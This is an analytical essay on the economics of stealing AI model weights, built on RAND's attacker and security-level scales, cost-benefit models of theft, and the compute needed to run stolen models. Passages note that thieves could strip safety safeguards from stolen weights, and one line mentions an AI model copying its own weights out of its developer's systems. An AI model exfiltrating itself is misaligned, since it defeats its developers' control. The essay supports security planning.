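# The economics of stealing AI model weights

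## What model weights are, who might steal them, and what is on record

Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of these numbers and a comparatively small program that does arithmetic with them. Anyone who has a copy of the numbers and enough computers can run the model without having paid to train it. This makes weights an obvious target for theft, but stealing them may not be profitable, because breaking into a well-guarded company can cost a great deal and a leading model may be ordinary by next year.

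### How weights come about, and how easily they travel

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. Each unit passes signals to units in the next layer, and the strength of each connection is called a weight. Training sets the weights, which no one could write by hand. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes the process. The model processes an example and produces an output, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples.

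The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the result in post-training, which needs less computing power but much more human labour. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, which reads the weights without changing them.

Nearly all of the expense of a model comes before its weights file exists. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Two years earlier, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American nonprofit research organisation RAND quoted training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated the computing cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, GPT-4's training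 budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

Copying the file costs next to nothing, and the copy works exactly as well as the original, which stays in place. RAND puts the size of frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their day, in the terabytes. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. A connection of one gigabit per second would transfer them in under five hours.

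The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat, because a transfer of several terabytes is easier to notice or block than an email attachment. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the developer has to keep the weights on machines that answer outside requests, where they are harder to protect than in offline storage.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples of these open-weight models. Publication is irreversible because a hosting site can take the file down but cannot delete the copies people have already made. Nobody needs to steal published weights, so the targets are closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access.

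### Weights, methods and outputs

Besides weights, a thief who wants a rival's capability could go after algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines these as the new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are very small. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which most current language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

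Stolen weights are immediately useful to anyone who can run them. A stolen insight is useful only to a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to train models, but it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. The two overlap somewhat, because someone who has the weights can work out part of how their developers produced them.

Outputs are the easiest to get, since the developer sells them. A customer can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and it produces an imitation of the model rather than the model itself, which a thief would get by stealing the weights. In a joint advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse Chinese AI companies of distillation on a large scale.

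RAND concentrated on weights for two reasons. First, an attacker who steals the weights does not need the computing power, training data or methods used to produce them. The attacker needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the structure of the weights may reveal. Second, a large file that few people need to read directly is easier to guard than a design that dozens of engineers know.

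Theft can also hurt people other than the developer, and the developer's finances reflect only part of that harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are encoded in the weights, so someone who has the file can remove them and pass on the altered model. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that gives a legitimate company reason to be careful.

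### Who the thieves might be

Hobbyists, criminals, rival firms, employees and governments could all want to steal a frontier model, but their capabilities differ enormously. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. The budget for each class is an upper limit for one operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
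|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some security expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial espionage organisations, disgruntled employees |
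| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of targets |

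The classes describe operations rather than the groups that run them. An intelligence agency that gives one officer a few weeks and a small budget may be mounting something close to an OC2 attack, even if the agency is capable of more. Rival firms have no class of their own, but industrial espionage organisations fall under OC3, and a company with its government's help could presumably reach a higher class. Insiders and criminal syndicates are both in OC3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures required only partly overlap.

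The budget ceiling for an OC4 operation, ten million dollars, is a small fraction of what a leading system costs to develop, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint RAND's judgement that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 such operations a year. The ceiling for OC5 is a billion dollars, for which a state might train a model of its own. These ceilings are a rough guide at best, since they leave out the infrastructure and access that states have built up over decades, but they show that whether stealing a model is cheaper than training one depends on how well the weights are protected.

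For the locks there is a matching scale of security levels:

- **SL1** can likely thwart amateur attempts.
- **SL2** can likely thwart most opportunistic attacks by professionals.
- **SL3** can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4** can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state agencies.
- **SL5** "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

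RAND's researchers were willing to say "likely" about the first four security levels, but not about SL5.

Developers seem to be some way below the highest security level. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on SL5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. Thiergart called this a personal assessment, and added that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which even SL2 rules out. The situation had not obviously improved a year and a half later, when Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relayed a report that security assessments put both companies below Level 3. This account is second-hand and deserves some caution, but if it is right, neither company could count on stopping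 a serious criminal group or a determined employee, let alone an intelligence service.

Thiergart also recommends that developers treat AI systems as possible insider threats. But a model that copies its own weights out of a developer's systems is a separate problem, which an analysis of what thieves spend and gain has to set aside.

### What the public record contains

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, although intruders had broken into other systems at AI companies, including Microsoft's email.

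The finding appears to hold at the end of 2026. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) ("Concern in the US"), an Israeli news story of December 6 on the same security assessments, describes the theft of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as a possibility. A journalist who knew of an actual case would very likely have mentioned it.

Model weights have also leaked without any known break-in. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, began giving its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had released it. In both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders, one of whom seems to have passed them on. RAND counted "at least one known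 case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model of its time had leaked and could not be recovered.

The leaks did little visible damage. Within weeks hobbyists were running LLaMA on ordinary laptops, which may have worried people concerned about misuse, but Meta had no LLaMA sales to lose. That July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and it was still releasing Llama models with open weights in 2025. Mistral described the leaked file as an old model, and within a month it was selling access to a stronger one.

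A company that earns billions from a closed frontier model has much more to lose than Meta, which was giving its model away to researchers, or Mistral, whose model was already out of date. No such loss is on record so far, so these two cases don't show that losing weights is harmless.

### How much the silence is worth

The theft of model weights is easy to miss because the thief can take a copy and leave the owner's weights in place. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on detected attacks will therefore be too low, especially for the most capable attackers. Victims can also have reasons to keep quiet, such as the need to reassure customers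 and investors.

Let *q* be the chance that a theft, if it had happened, would be public knowledge by now. The absence of any recorded theft then multiplies the odds that one has occurred by (1 − *q*). Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that a certain kind of attacker has already taken frontier weights. If 90% of such thefts would have become public, the empty record lowers that probability to about 9%. If only 20% would have, the probability falls to about 44%.

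Those values of *q* are invented, but the real ones surely differ from thief to thief. A criminal has to sell the file or use it for extortion to make money, and both mean telling somebody. If a rival firm offers the stolen model to customers, they can compare it with the original. Users noticed that the leaked Mistral file resembled the company's commercial model before the company said anything. An intelligence agency can run its copy for its own staff and never mention it. The public record is therefore decent evidence that criminals have not been trading in frontier weights, but it provides little evidence about states.

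Another possible explanation for the silence is that the most capable attackers considered stealing weights and decided it wasn't worthwhile, because they could build a similar model, wait for a free one, or train on purchased outputs. From outside, this would look much the same as states stealing weights in secret, but the two cases call for quite different spending on security.

To tell them apart, we need to work out when stealing a model pays. That depends on what the copy is worth, how long it stays valuable, what the alternatives cost and what it takes to break in. The answer affects how much protection is worth buying, both for a developer that counts its own losses and for a society that would bear the rest.

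## The thief's decision as a calculation

Economists analyse theft like any other use of time and money. In the article *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker argued that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. On this account, thieves differ from other people in their costs and benefits rather than their psychology.

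Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, applied the idea to computer break-ins. They calculated the expected profit from a theft as the chance of success times the value of the loot, minus the chance of conviction times the fine. Security is good enough to stop a thief once that profit no longer covers the cost of finding a way in. Their main subject was the outsider who finds one flaw in a widely used program and robs one organisation after another, spreading the cost of finding the flaw over many victims. Only a few companies have frontier weights, so a weight thief is more like the insiders and rival firms that Schechter and Smith mention briefly, who target one organisation or a handful. The loot from a single victim has to cover the cost of the break-in.

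For weights, the rule is to steal if

*pW* > *c* + *qF*

where *p* is the chance that the operation succeeds, *W* the gain from success, *c* the cost of the operation, *q* the chance of exposure and *F* the penalty for it. Exposure here means any discovery that costs the thief something, whether or not the public hears of it, and it can follow a failed attempt as well as a successful one. Schechter and Smith count confiscated loot as part of the fine. But no court can confiscate a file that a foreign intelligence agency has already copied, so *F* mostly consists of things like prosecution, sanctions and retaliation.

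### What a successful thief gains

*W* is roughly the cost of training the model if the thief's only other option is to train the same model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers a future in which training runs stop growing. Stolen weights would then be worth just the training cost they save, which Ord says has been falling about fourfold a year. But a thief can also wait for somebody to publish an equivalent model.

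Suppose a capability is worth *v* a month to the thief, after subtracting the cost of the computers that run it. Month 0 is when the capability first appears in a closed model. The thief has a stolen copy running from month *d*, and an open-weight equivalent arrives in month *L*. The thief could instead build its own version for *R* and have it ready by month *t*.

Compared with waiting, theft brings the capability forward from month *L* to month *d*, which is worth *v*(*L* − *d*). From month *L* onwards the thief is no better off than someone who waited. Compared with building, theft saves *R* and brings the capability forward from month *t* to month *d*, so the gain is *R* + *v*(*t* − *d*). A thief who decided against stealing would take the better of these alternatives, and the gain from theft is therefore the smaller of the two amounts:

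*W* = min[*v*(*L* − *d*), *R* + *v*(*t* − *d*)]

If *d* exceeds *L*, *W* is zero, because a free equivalent is available before the thief can use the stolen copy. Ord's answer, *W* = *R*, holds when no free equivalent is expected and stealing takes as long as building. Other alternatives, such as subscribing to the model or distilling it, would each add a term to the comparison, which could lower *W* but not raise it.

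### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, the capability is worth $150 million a month, and a free equivalent is due after 6 months. The thief could build its own model for $1 billion by month 5, or have a stolen copy running by month 2. The theft costs $50 million to attempt and has a 30% chance of success, and the expected penalty, *qF*, is $40 million.

Theft gives the thief four more months of use than waiting would, worth $600 million. Compared with building a model, it saves $1 billion and gives three more months of use, for a total benefit of $1.45 billion. *W* is the smaller figure, $600 million. The expected gain is 30% of *W*, or $180 million. Theft pays because this is twice the $90 million on the other side of the inequality. Each further month of delay reduces the expected gain by $45 million, so theft stops paying once *d* passes 4 months, when the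 free equivalent is still two months away.

In a later lecture, Becker observed that rational criminals would be willing to spend up to the amount they steal. Allowing for the risk of failure and the expected penalty, this thief would spend at most $140 million on the operation. That is well above the $10 million ceiling RAND gives for a standard operation by a leading state agency (OC4), and well below the $1 billion ceiling for a top-priority one (OC5). With these figures, a state would steal the model if a standard operation had a 30% chance of working, but not if the defences forced it to spend close to $1 billion.

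The billion-dollar training cost did not affect the result, because waiting is better than building whenever *R* is greater than *v*(*L* − *t*), the value of having the capability in the months between finishing one's own model and being able to download a free one. In the example, that period is one month, worth $150 million. Once *R* is above $150 million, a further rise in training cost does not raise *W*. The table shows the same calculation with a more expensive model and with a lag of 24 months.

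| Free equivalent after | Cost to build | Gain over waiting | Gain over building | *W* | Expected gain (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1 billion | $600 million | $1.45 billion | $600 million | $180 million |
| 6 months | $3 billion | $600 million | $3.45 billion | $600 million | $180 million |
| 24 months | $1 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.45 billion | $1.45 billion | $435 million |
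| 24 months | $3 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.45 billion | $3.3 billion | $990 million |

With a lag of 24 months and a training cost *R* of $1 billion, building is a better alternative than waiting, and *W* is $1.45 billion. Each extra dollar of training cost adds a dollar to *W* until *R* reaches $2.85 billion, the value of the 19 months between month 5 and month 24. Above that, waiting is the better alternative, and *W* stays at $3.3 billion however expensive training becomes. If *R* is held at $1 billion, building becomes better than waiting once the lag reaches just under 12 months.

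Training costs can still matter indirectly. If a model is so expensive that nobody can afford to train an equivalent and give it away, *L* gets longer. Expensive models also tend to be more capable, which raises *v*. But at least while the open-weight lag is short, it is a better guide than training cost to how tempting a developer's weights are.

### Loosening the assumptions

A capability is unlikely to be worth the same amount every month. If being early matters, for instance because customers or targets adapt, the first months are worth the most, and a delayed thief misses them. Suppose the $900 million of value in the example falls steadily from $250 million in the first month to $50 million in the sixth. A thief who starts after two months then gains $440 million instead of $600 million, and theft stops paying at a delay of about 2.8 months instead of 4.

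The effects of an early start could also last beyond month *L*, in which case the formula understates *W*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI that speeds up AI research could quickly open a large gap between competitors. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, gives the example of an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. A lagging country could steal the model and use it to overtake the leader, and getting a free copy some months later would do little to make up for missing that chance. This seems to be the formula's most serious limitation, though it applies mainly to models that are very good at AI research.

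No thief knows *L* in advance, but this uncertainty does not necessarily reduce the average gain. If the free equivalent is equally likely to arrive after 3 months or after 9, the average gain is $600 million, the same as if it were certain to arrive after 6. If it is equally likely to arrive after 1 month or after 11, the average is slightly higher, at $675 million, because a release after 1 month reduces the copy's value to zero and the value cannot fall further. The greater risk for the thief is overestimating the lag. With the other figures unchanged, the operation loses money on average if the lag is shorter than 4 months.

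The length of the operation is a bigger problem for the thief. An operation in RAND's OC4 category occupies 100 people for a year. If an open-weight equivalent comes out six months after the model, the operation has to begin well before the model exists. The thief must therefore either pay most of *c* without knowing how good the model will be, or get into the developer's systems early and stay there.

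A thief may also get more than one try. Three independent attempts with a 30% chance each would succeed at least once about 66% of the time, but each attempt costs money, retrying takes time, and a developer who notices the first attempt will tighten its defences. Banerjee suggests that attackers may therefore have only "one chance", but adds that it would not be surprising if they had many, because security is hard.

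The thief's attitude to risk also matters. The rule treats a 40% chance of losing $100 million and a 4% chance of losing $1 billion as equal, since both have an expected cost of $40 million. Becker showed that the rare, heavy penalty is more likely to deter someone who dislikes risk, while the likelier, lighter one is more likely to deter someone who likes it. He read the American crime statistics of the time as evidence that offenders generally liked risk. A state that runs a hundred large operations a year can average out its losses, so it is probably close to neutral, at least about money. The same reasoning does not apply to an executive who might go to prison.

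Finally, the formula assumes that the thief wants to use the model. A criminal who steals it to sell earns the sale price instead, and no buyer should pay more than its own *W*, although the criminal may sell to several buyers. Banerjee guesses that some states might pay more than $100 million, but doubts that the weights are worth much money if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

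### When the aim is to close a rival's lead

States consider more than what a model earns. In *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage*, Whitney and Gaisford (1999) distinguish between the costs that spying saves a country's firms and the strategic effects it can have on those firms' competition with foreign firms. *R* covers the cost savings. A state may also value theft because it means a rival is no longer the only one with a capability. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage.

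If the state cares about each month in which its rival is ahead, this has the same effect as a higher *v*. Suppose it values each month of parity at another $150 million, which doubles *v* to $300 million. In the six-month example, *W* rises to $1.2 billion, and theft pays until *d* reaches 5 months instead of 4. The gain still disappears at month *L*, because the free equivalent would have ended the rival's lead then anyway.

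In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) compiled publicly disclosed espionage incidents against American firms from 1995 to 2024. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years, with effects lasting up to a decade. Firms where espionage attempts failed showed no such decline, which supports the view that the theft itself caused the harm.

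A state that counts such harm as its own gain would add a sum *D* to the left side of the rule, making it *p*(*W* + *D*) > *c* + *qF*. In the example, a *D* of more than $300 million would justify the operation even if the stolen copy were useless. Stealing weights probably would not produce a *D* that large when the lag is short. An AI developer whose model will have a free equivalent by the summer would soon lose its exclusivity anyway, so it loses much less from a theft than a firm whose secret would have lasted ten years.

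Stealing weights may not be the cheapest way to hurt a rival, either. *Against racing to AGI* notes that less ambitious operations could also erase a substantial part of an actor's lead, so a state that wants to deny a rival its lead has to consider them too. Players in simulated AI races do seem to find theft attractive. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that stealing weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common moves across all its games, that players often did it in secret, and that victims frequently found out only near the end. Players don't pay for the operation or face sanctions, though, so this is better evidence about *W* than about the decision as a whole.

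### Lasting access

The calculation so far covers a thief who takes one model and leaves. An intruder who stays inside the developer's systems can also take later models without paying for another break-in.

Schechter and Smith calculated the value of a flaw that a thief can use repeatedly. If each use carries a chance *x* of discovery, after which the victims repair the flaw, the expected number of uses is 1 + (1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)² + …, which equals 1/*x*. The flaw is therefore worth the profit from one theft divided by *x*, so doubling the chance of discovery halves the flaw's value.

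The same reasoning applies to an intruder in a single company. Suppose each theft of a new model has a one-in-four chance of ending the intruder's access, so a successful intruder takes four models on average. Suppose also that each model is worth $600 million to the thief and each theft after the first adds $40 million to the expected penalty. The expected gain is 30% of $2.4 billion, or $720 million. The expected cost is $126 million: $50 million for the operation, $40 million for the first theft and 30% of $120 million for the other three. The net gain is $594 million, compared with $90 million for a single theft.

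Lasting access also makes a short lag before a free equivalent arrives less of an obstacle. In the example, a single stolen model has to be worth at least $300 million for the thief to break even, which takes two months of use. If the thief steals four models, each has to be worth only $105 million, which takes about three weeks. The thief is also likely to get a new model sooner, because they are already inside when the developer finishes it. A series of thefts can therefore be profitable even when none of them would be on its own.

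The victim may respond to the threat of theft by cutting back its research. *Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) models a firm that is working towards a breakthrough and a less inventive rival that may have a permanent, undetectable view of its work. The firm carries on only while it thinks the probability that the breakthrough is possible exceeds *k*/(*ηV*), where *k* is the running cost of research, *η* is the rate at which a feasible breakthrough arrives and *V* is the expected profit from it. If spying is likely, *V* is lower, so the firm gives up sooner and leaves the spy less to steal. A spy that can look only once has to decide when, because early on there may be nothing to take and later the firm may already be on the market. A spy with lasting access doesn't face that decision, but has more to lose if the firm cuts back its research.

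The thief can also give itself away by using what it has taken. Banerjee points out that a developer could plant a hidden trigger phrase in its model and test any suspicious rival service for it. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang 2024) studies how someone should use secret information about an opponent when succeeding suspiciously often would lose them the advantage. Suppose the opponent breaks off contact once it puts the other side's success rate above one in four. To prevent that, the holder of the secret must fail on purpose about three times for every success, which is worthwhile only if a gain one round later counts for at least 82% of a gain now. Someone less patient does better by using the secret freely and accepting being found out. The opponent in Wang's model follows a fixed rule and never suspects a deliberate failure, so the exact number means little, but the trade-off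 is real. A thief who also wants to steal the next model has to use this one discreetly, which lowers *v*.

The thief may also wait before taking anything. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, calculate when to use a method of attack that may stop working once it is used. The answer depends on how likely the method is to still work after being used, how likely it is to still work later if unused, and how much the stakes vary. If the stakes are constant, it is best to use the method as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Waiting is better if a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest and the method would probably be discovered if used but keep working if unused.

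In one of their illustrations, a die roll sets the stakes each year, and using the attack halves its chance of surviving until the next. If an unused attack has only a 10% chance of lasting the year, its owner should use it whatever the roll, but if it is certain to last, the owner should wait for a four or higher.

An intruder who expects the first large transfer of weights to set off an alarm may therefore pass up several ordinary models and wait for one worth much more. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see while the stakes are low. If a developer has had nothing stolen so far, it may have kept intruders out, or they may be waiting for a more valuable model.

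## What stolen weights are worth, and what it takes to run them

The earlier example valued a capability at $150 million a month but did not specify how the thief would use it. A criminal who wants one copy to help break into banks needs far fewer chips than a government that wants ten thousand copies to do research, and the two benefit from the weights in quite different ways. Banerjee argues that a thief would earn little by selling the public access to a stolen model, and that the most valuable target is a model its developer has not yet released. Testing that argument requires a rough estimate of what a stolen model costs to run.

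### What one copy needs

Developers rarely disclose the size of their closed models, so the best guide is a large open-weight model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Most of them take up half a byte each, and the whole file is about 1.56 terabytes. K3 divides most of its weights into 896 blocks, called experts, and uses only 16 for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed. The next token may need different experts, and fetching them from a disk would be far too slow, so all the weights have to sit in the fast memory attached to the chips.

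Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips together have about 2.3 terabytes of such memory, which leaves a little room for the text the model is working on. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release note from the makers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a server of eight B300s and needs at least 16 of the smaller B200s.

*Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists a retail rent of $3.00 per chip per hour, so eight chips cost about $210,000 a year to rent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the purchase price at roughly $40,000 a chip, or $320,000 for eight, excluding the rest of the server. A criminal syndicate with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million could afford either.

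Software is a bigger obstacle than rent. Because K3 has an unusual design, vLLM's developers had to change how their program stores the earlier parts of a conversation and write new low-level code for the chips. Moonshot helped by publishing some of its own code, which an outside programmer then made faster. The company Inferact also trained a small model that predicts K3's next tokens for K3 to check in batches, which tripled the speed for a single user. Someone who steals a model with an unpublished design has to do this work without such help.

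The software also has to suit the chips. *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the cost at about $0.10 per million tokens, most of them input. SemiAnalysis measured $4.85 on the older H200. The higher cost is probably due to immature software as well as weaker hardware. The deployment report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* says that one serving program worked on these chips, while vLLM failed with a memory bug. A small team can evidently get a published model running on chips that the official instructions neglect, but it may pay dozens of times as much per token.

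A thief could take the developer's serving code along with the weights, but that code may be written for the wrong chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that Anthropic rents large numbers of Amazon and Google chips. A thief who wanted to run its models on Huawei hardware would have to convert the code. Such a conversion is feasible for at least one model, Kimi K3, since vLLM's *Kimi K3* links to a version for Huawei's Ascend chips.

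### From one copy to ten thousand agents

The hardware needed for a larger deployment depends on the length of both the input and the output. Suppose a million people each send 20 requests a day, with 8,000 tokens of input and a 1,000-token answer. The model would have to generate about 230,000 tokens a second on average, and perhaps three times that at the busiest hour. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could generate 400,000 tokens a second for requests of this length with Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights. Two racks would be enough for K2.6. If speed falls in proportion to size, K3 needs about five racks, or 360 chips.

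Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, need far more chips than a chatbot does. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar*, a B300 system handled about nine coding agents at once, each writing somewhat over 50 tokens a second. If the system had the minimum eight chips, ten thousand agents would need about 8,900 chips. They would write no more than the million people's chatbot does at its busiest, but a coding agent keeps rereading its files and notes, and on these figures it processes roughly a hundred tokens for every one it writes.

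| Use of Kimi K3 | Chips | Rent per year at $3 per chip-hour | Equivalent in Nvidia H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, running about nine coding agents | 8 | $210,000 | 20 |
| A million people sending 20 requests a day | 360 | $9.5 million | 900 |
| 10,000 coding agents working round the clock | 8,900 | $234 million | 22,000 |

The last column gives the chips' combined computing power in H100s, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The figures for users and agents are rough, and a stolen frontier model could be bigger than K3. An operation with thousands of chips also needs a data centre and staff to run it, so only large companies and governments could manage one.

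### Selling access

Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices if it resold a stolen model publicly, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Scale matters less than this suggests. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 costs a large cloud company $2.26 an hour, and the retail rate of $3.00 is only about a third higher. *Is a compute crunch coming?* guesses that OpenAI sells its GPT models at a gross margin of about 50%, so running them takes up about half the price. At that margin, a thief whose running costs were a third higher than OpenAI's could charge up to a third less than OpenAI without losing money.

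The developer could respond by cutting its price to a level the thief can't match, so Banerjee's conclusion probably still holds. The thief would also have trouble finding customers, who would have to trust a known thief with their data. Even legitimate sellers with good models can struggle. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

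Banerjee allows one exception, a stolen model that is better value than anything on the market because its developer has not released it. The developer could win the customers back by releasing the model, although Banerjee concedes that bureaucracy might delay the release. A developer that had held the model back because of safety concerns or a shortage of chips might not be able to release it at all.

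### Using the model privately

A company that can subscribe to a model saves at most the subscription price by stealing it. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allows some software engineers up to $300 a day in tokens. For 10,000 engineers and 250 working days, that comes to $750 million a year. If the developer's margin is 50%, running a stolen copy would cost about half as much, so the thief would save at most $375 million a year. A company large enough to save that much also has a great deal to lose in court.

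Private use is worth more to people who can't or won't subscribe. An intelligence agency may not want to show its questions to a foreign company, and a developer may refuse to serve some countries. For these users, the alternative is the best open-weight model, which was about four months behind the closed frontier in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Removing the safeguards

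Banerjee lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as uses for a stolen model without its safeguards. These uses need very different amounts of hardware. A group that wants advice on a weapon, or a few agents to look for flaws in a bank's software, can manage with one eight-chip server. Monitoring a population means reading millions of messages, which could take thousands of chips.

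The same group could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model without stealing anything, so theft gives it only the capabilities that the best open-weight model lacks. For many crimes, that advantage may be very small. It could be decisive if the frontier model is the first that can reliably find serious software flaws, or the first that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

### Reselling the weights to a state

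Banerjee thinks a state might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, and assumes that only countries racing to build human-level AI would buy them. But those countries are also the most likely to be able to steal the weights themselves. If a standard state operation costs $10 million, the top of RAND's range, and three in ten succeed, each success costs about $33 million, so a state that can wait has no reason to pay a criminal three times as much. A state might pay extra to get the weights sooner, or to be able to deny that it broke in.

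A better customer would be a country with plenty of chips and few skilled hackers. Banerjee's assumption rules out most such countries, perhaps too quickly, because a government might want a model for its army or police without planning to build its own.

### Publishing them

Publishing stolen weights earns the thief nothing, so the thief needs another motive. Banerjee thinks hacktivists might publish them because they believe AI should be free to all, but considers this very unlikely. Banerjee also expects states to avoid publishing weights, since the developer could recognise its own model and the diplomatic consequences would be serious.

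A state that wanted to end a rival's lead would have another reason to hesitate before publishing a stolen model. *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If China published an American company's model, that company's American competitors would be best equipped to run it.

### The compute gap between the United States and China

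China has an obvious motive for theft because its models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. It also has far fewer chips to run a stolen model on. *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the computing power sold since 2022 at about 10%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every known source of chips and estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

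About a million of those are in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely, and a thief might hesitate to load stolen weights onto someone else's machines. Excluding that million, the estimate for the whole country falls to about 1.8 million, close to the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

The gap between the largest Chinese and American sites is wider still. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's main AI site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the computers could use, and inferred from sales figures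 which chips Huawei had installed. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

Horinger could still, on paper, run 10,000 K3 agents more than three times over.

Larger Chinese sites are on the way. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger's computers at only 170 megawatts. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips to run its models. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so installing them may take a while. Epoch AI expects the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes that year to be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

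These comparisons count arithmetic operations, so they probably understate China's ability to run models. How fast a model writes depends largely on how fast the chips can read its weights from memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 950DT, if it sells for around $20,000, offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. China also bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are weak at arithmetic but, in ChinaTalk's view, arguably better than the H100 for running models. However, Huawei's software is less mature, which makes its chips less useful than their hardware specifications suggest.

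### How scarce chips affect the gain from theft

A shortage of chips makes theft more attractive because training a rival model becomes slower and more expensive. But it also makes the stolen weights less valuable, since the thief can run fewer copies. Which effect is larger depends on what the thief would do if they didn't steal the weights.

If a free equivalent is only months away, a thief who couldn't steal the weights would wait for it rather than build a model, so the shortage only reduces the gain from theft. In the example with a six-month lag, halving the value of the capability to $75 million a month halves the gain, from $600 million to $300 million.

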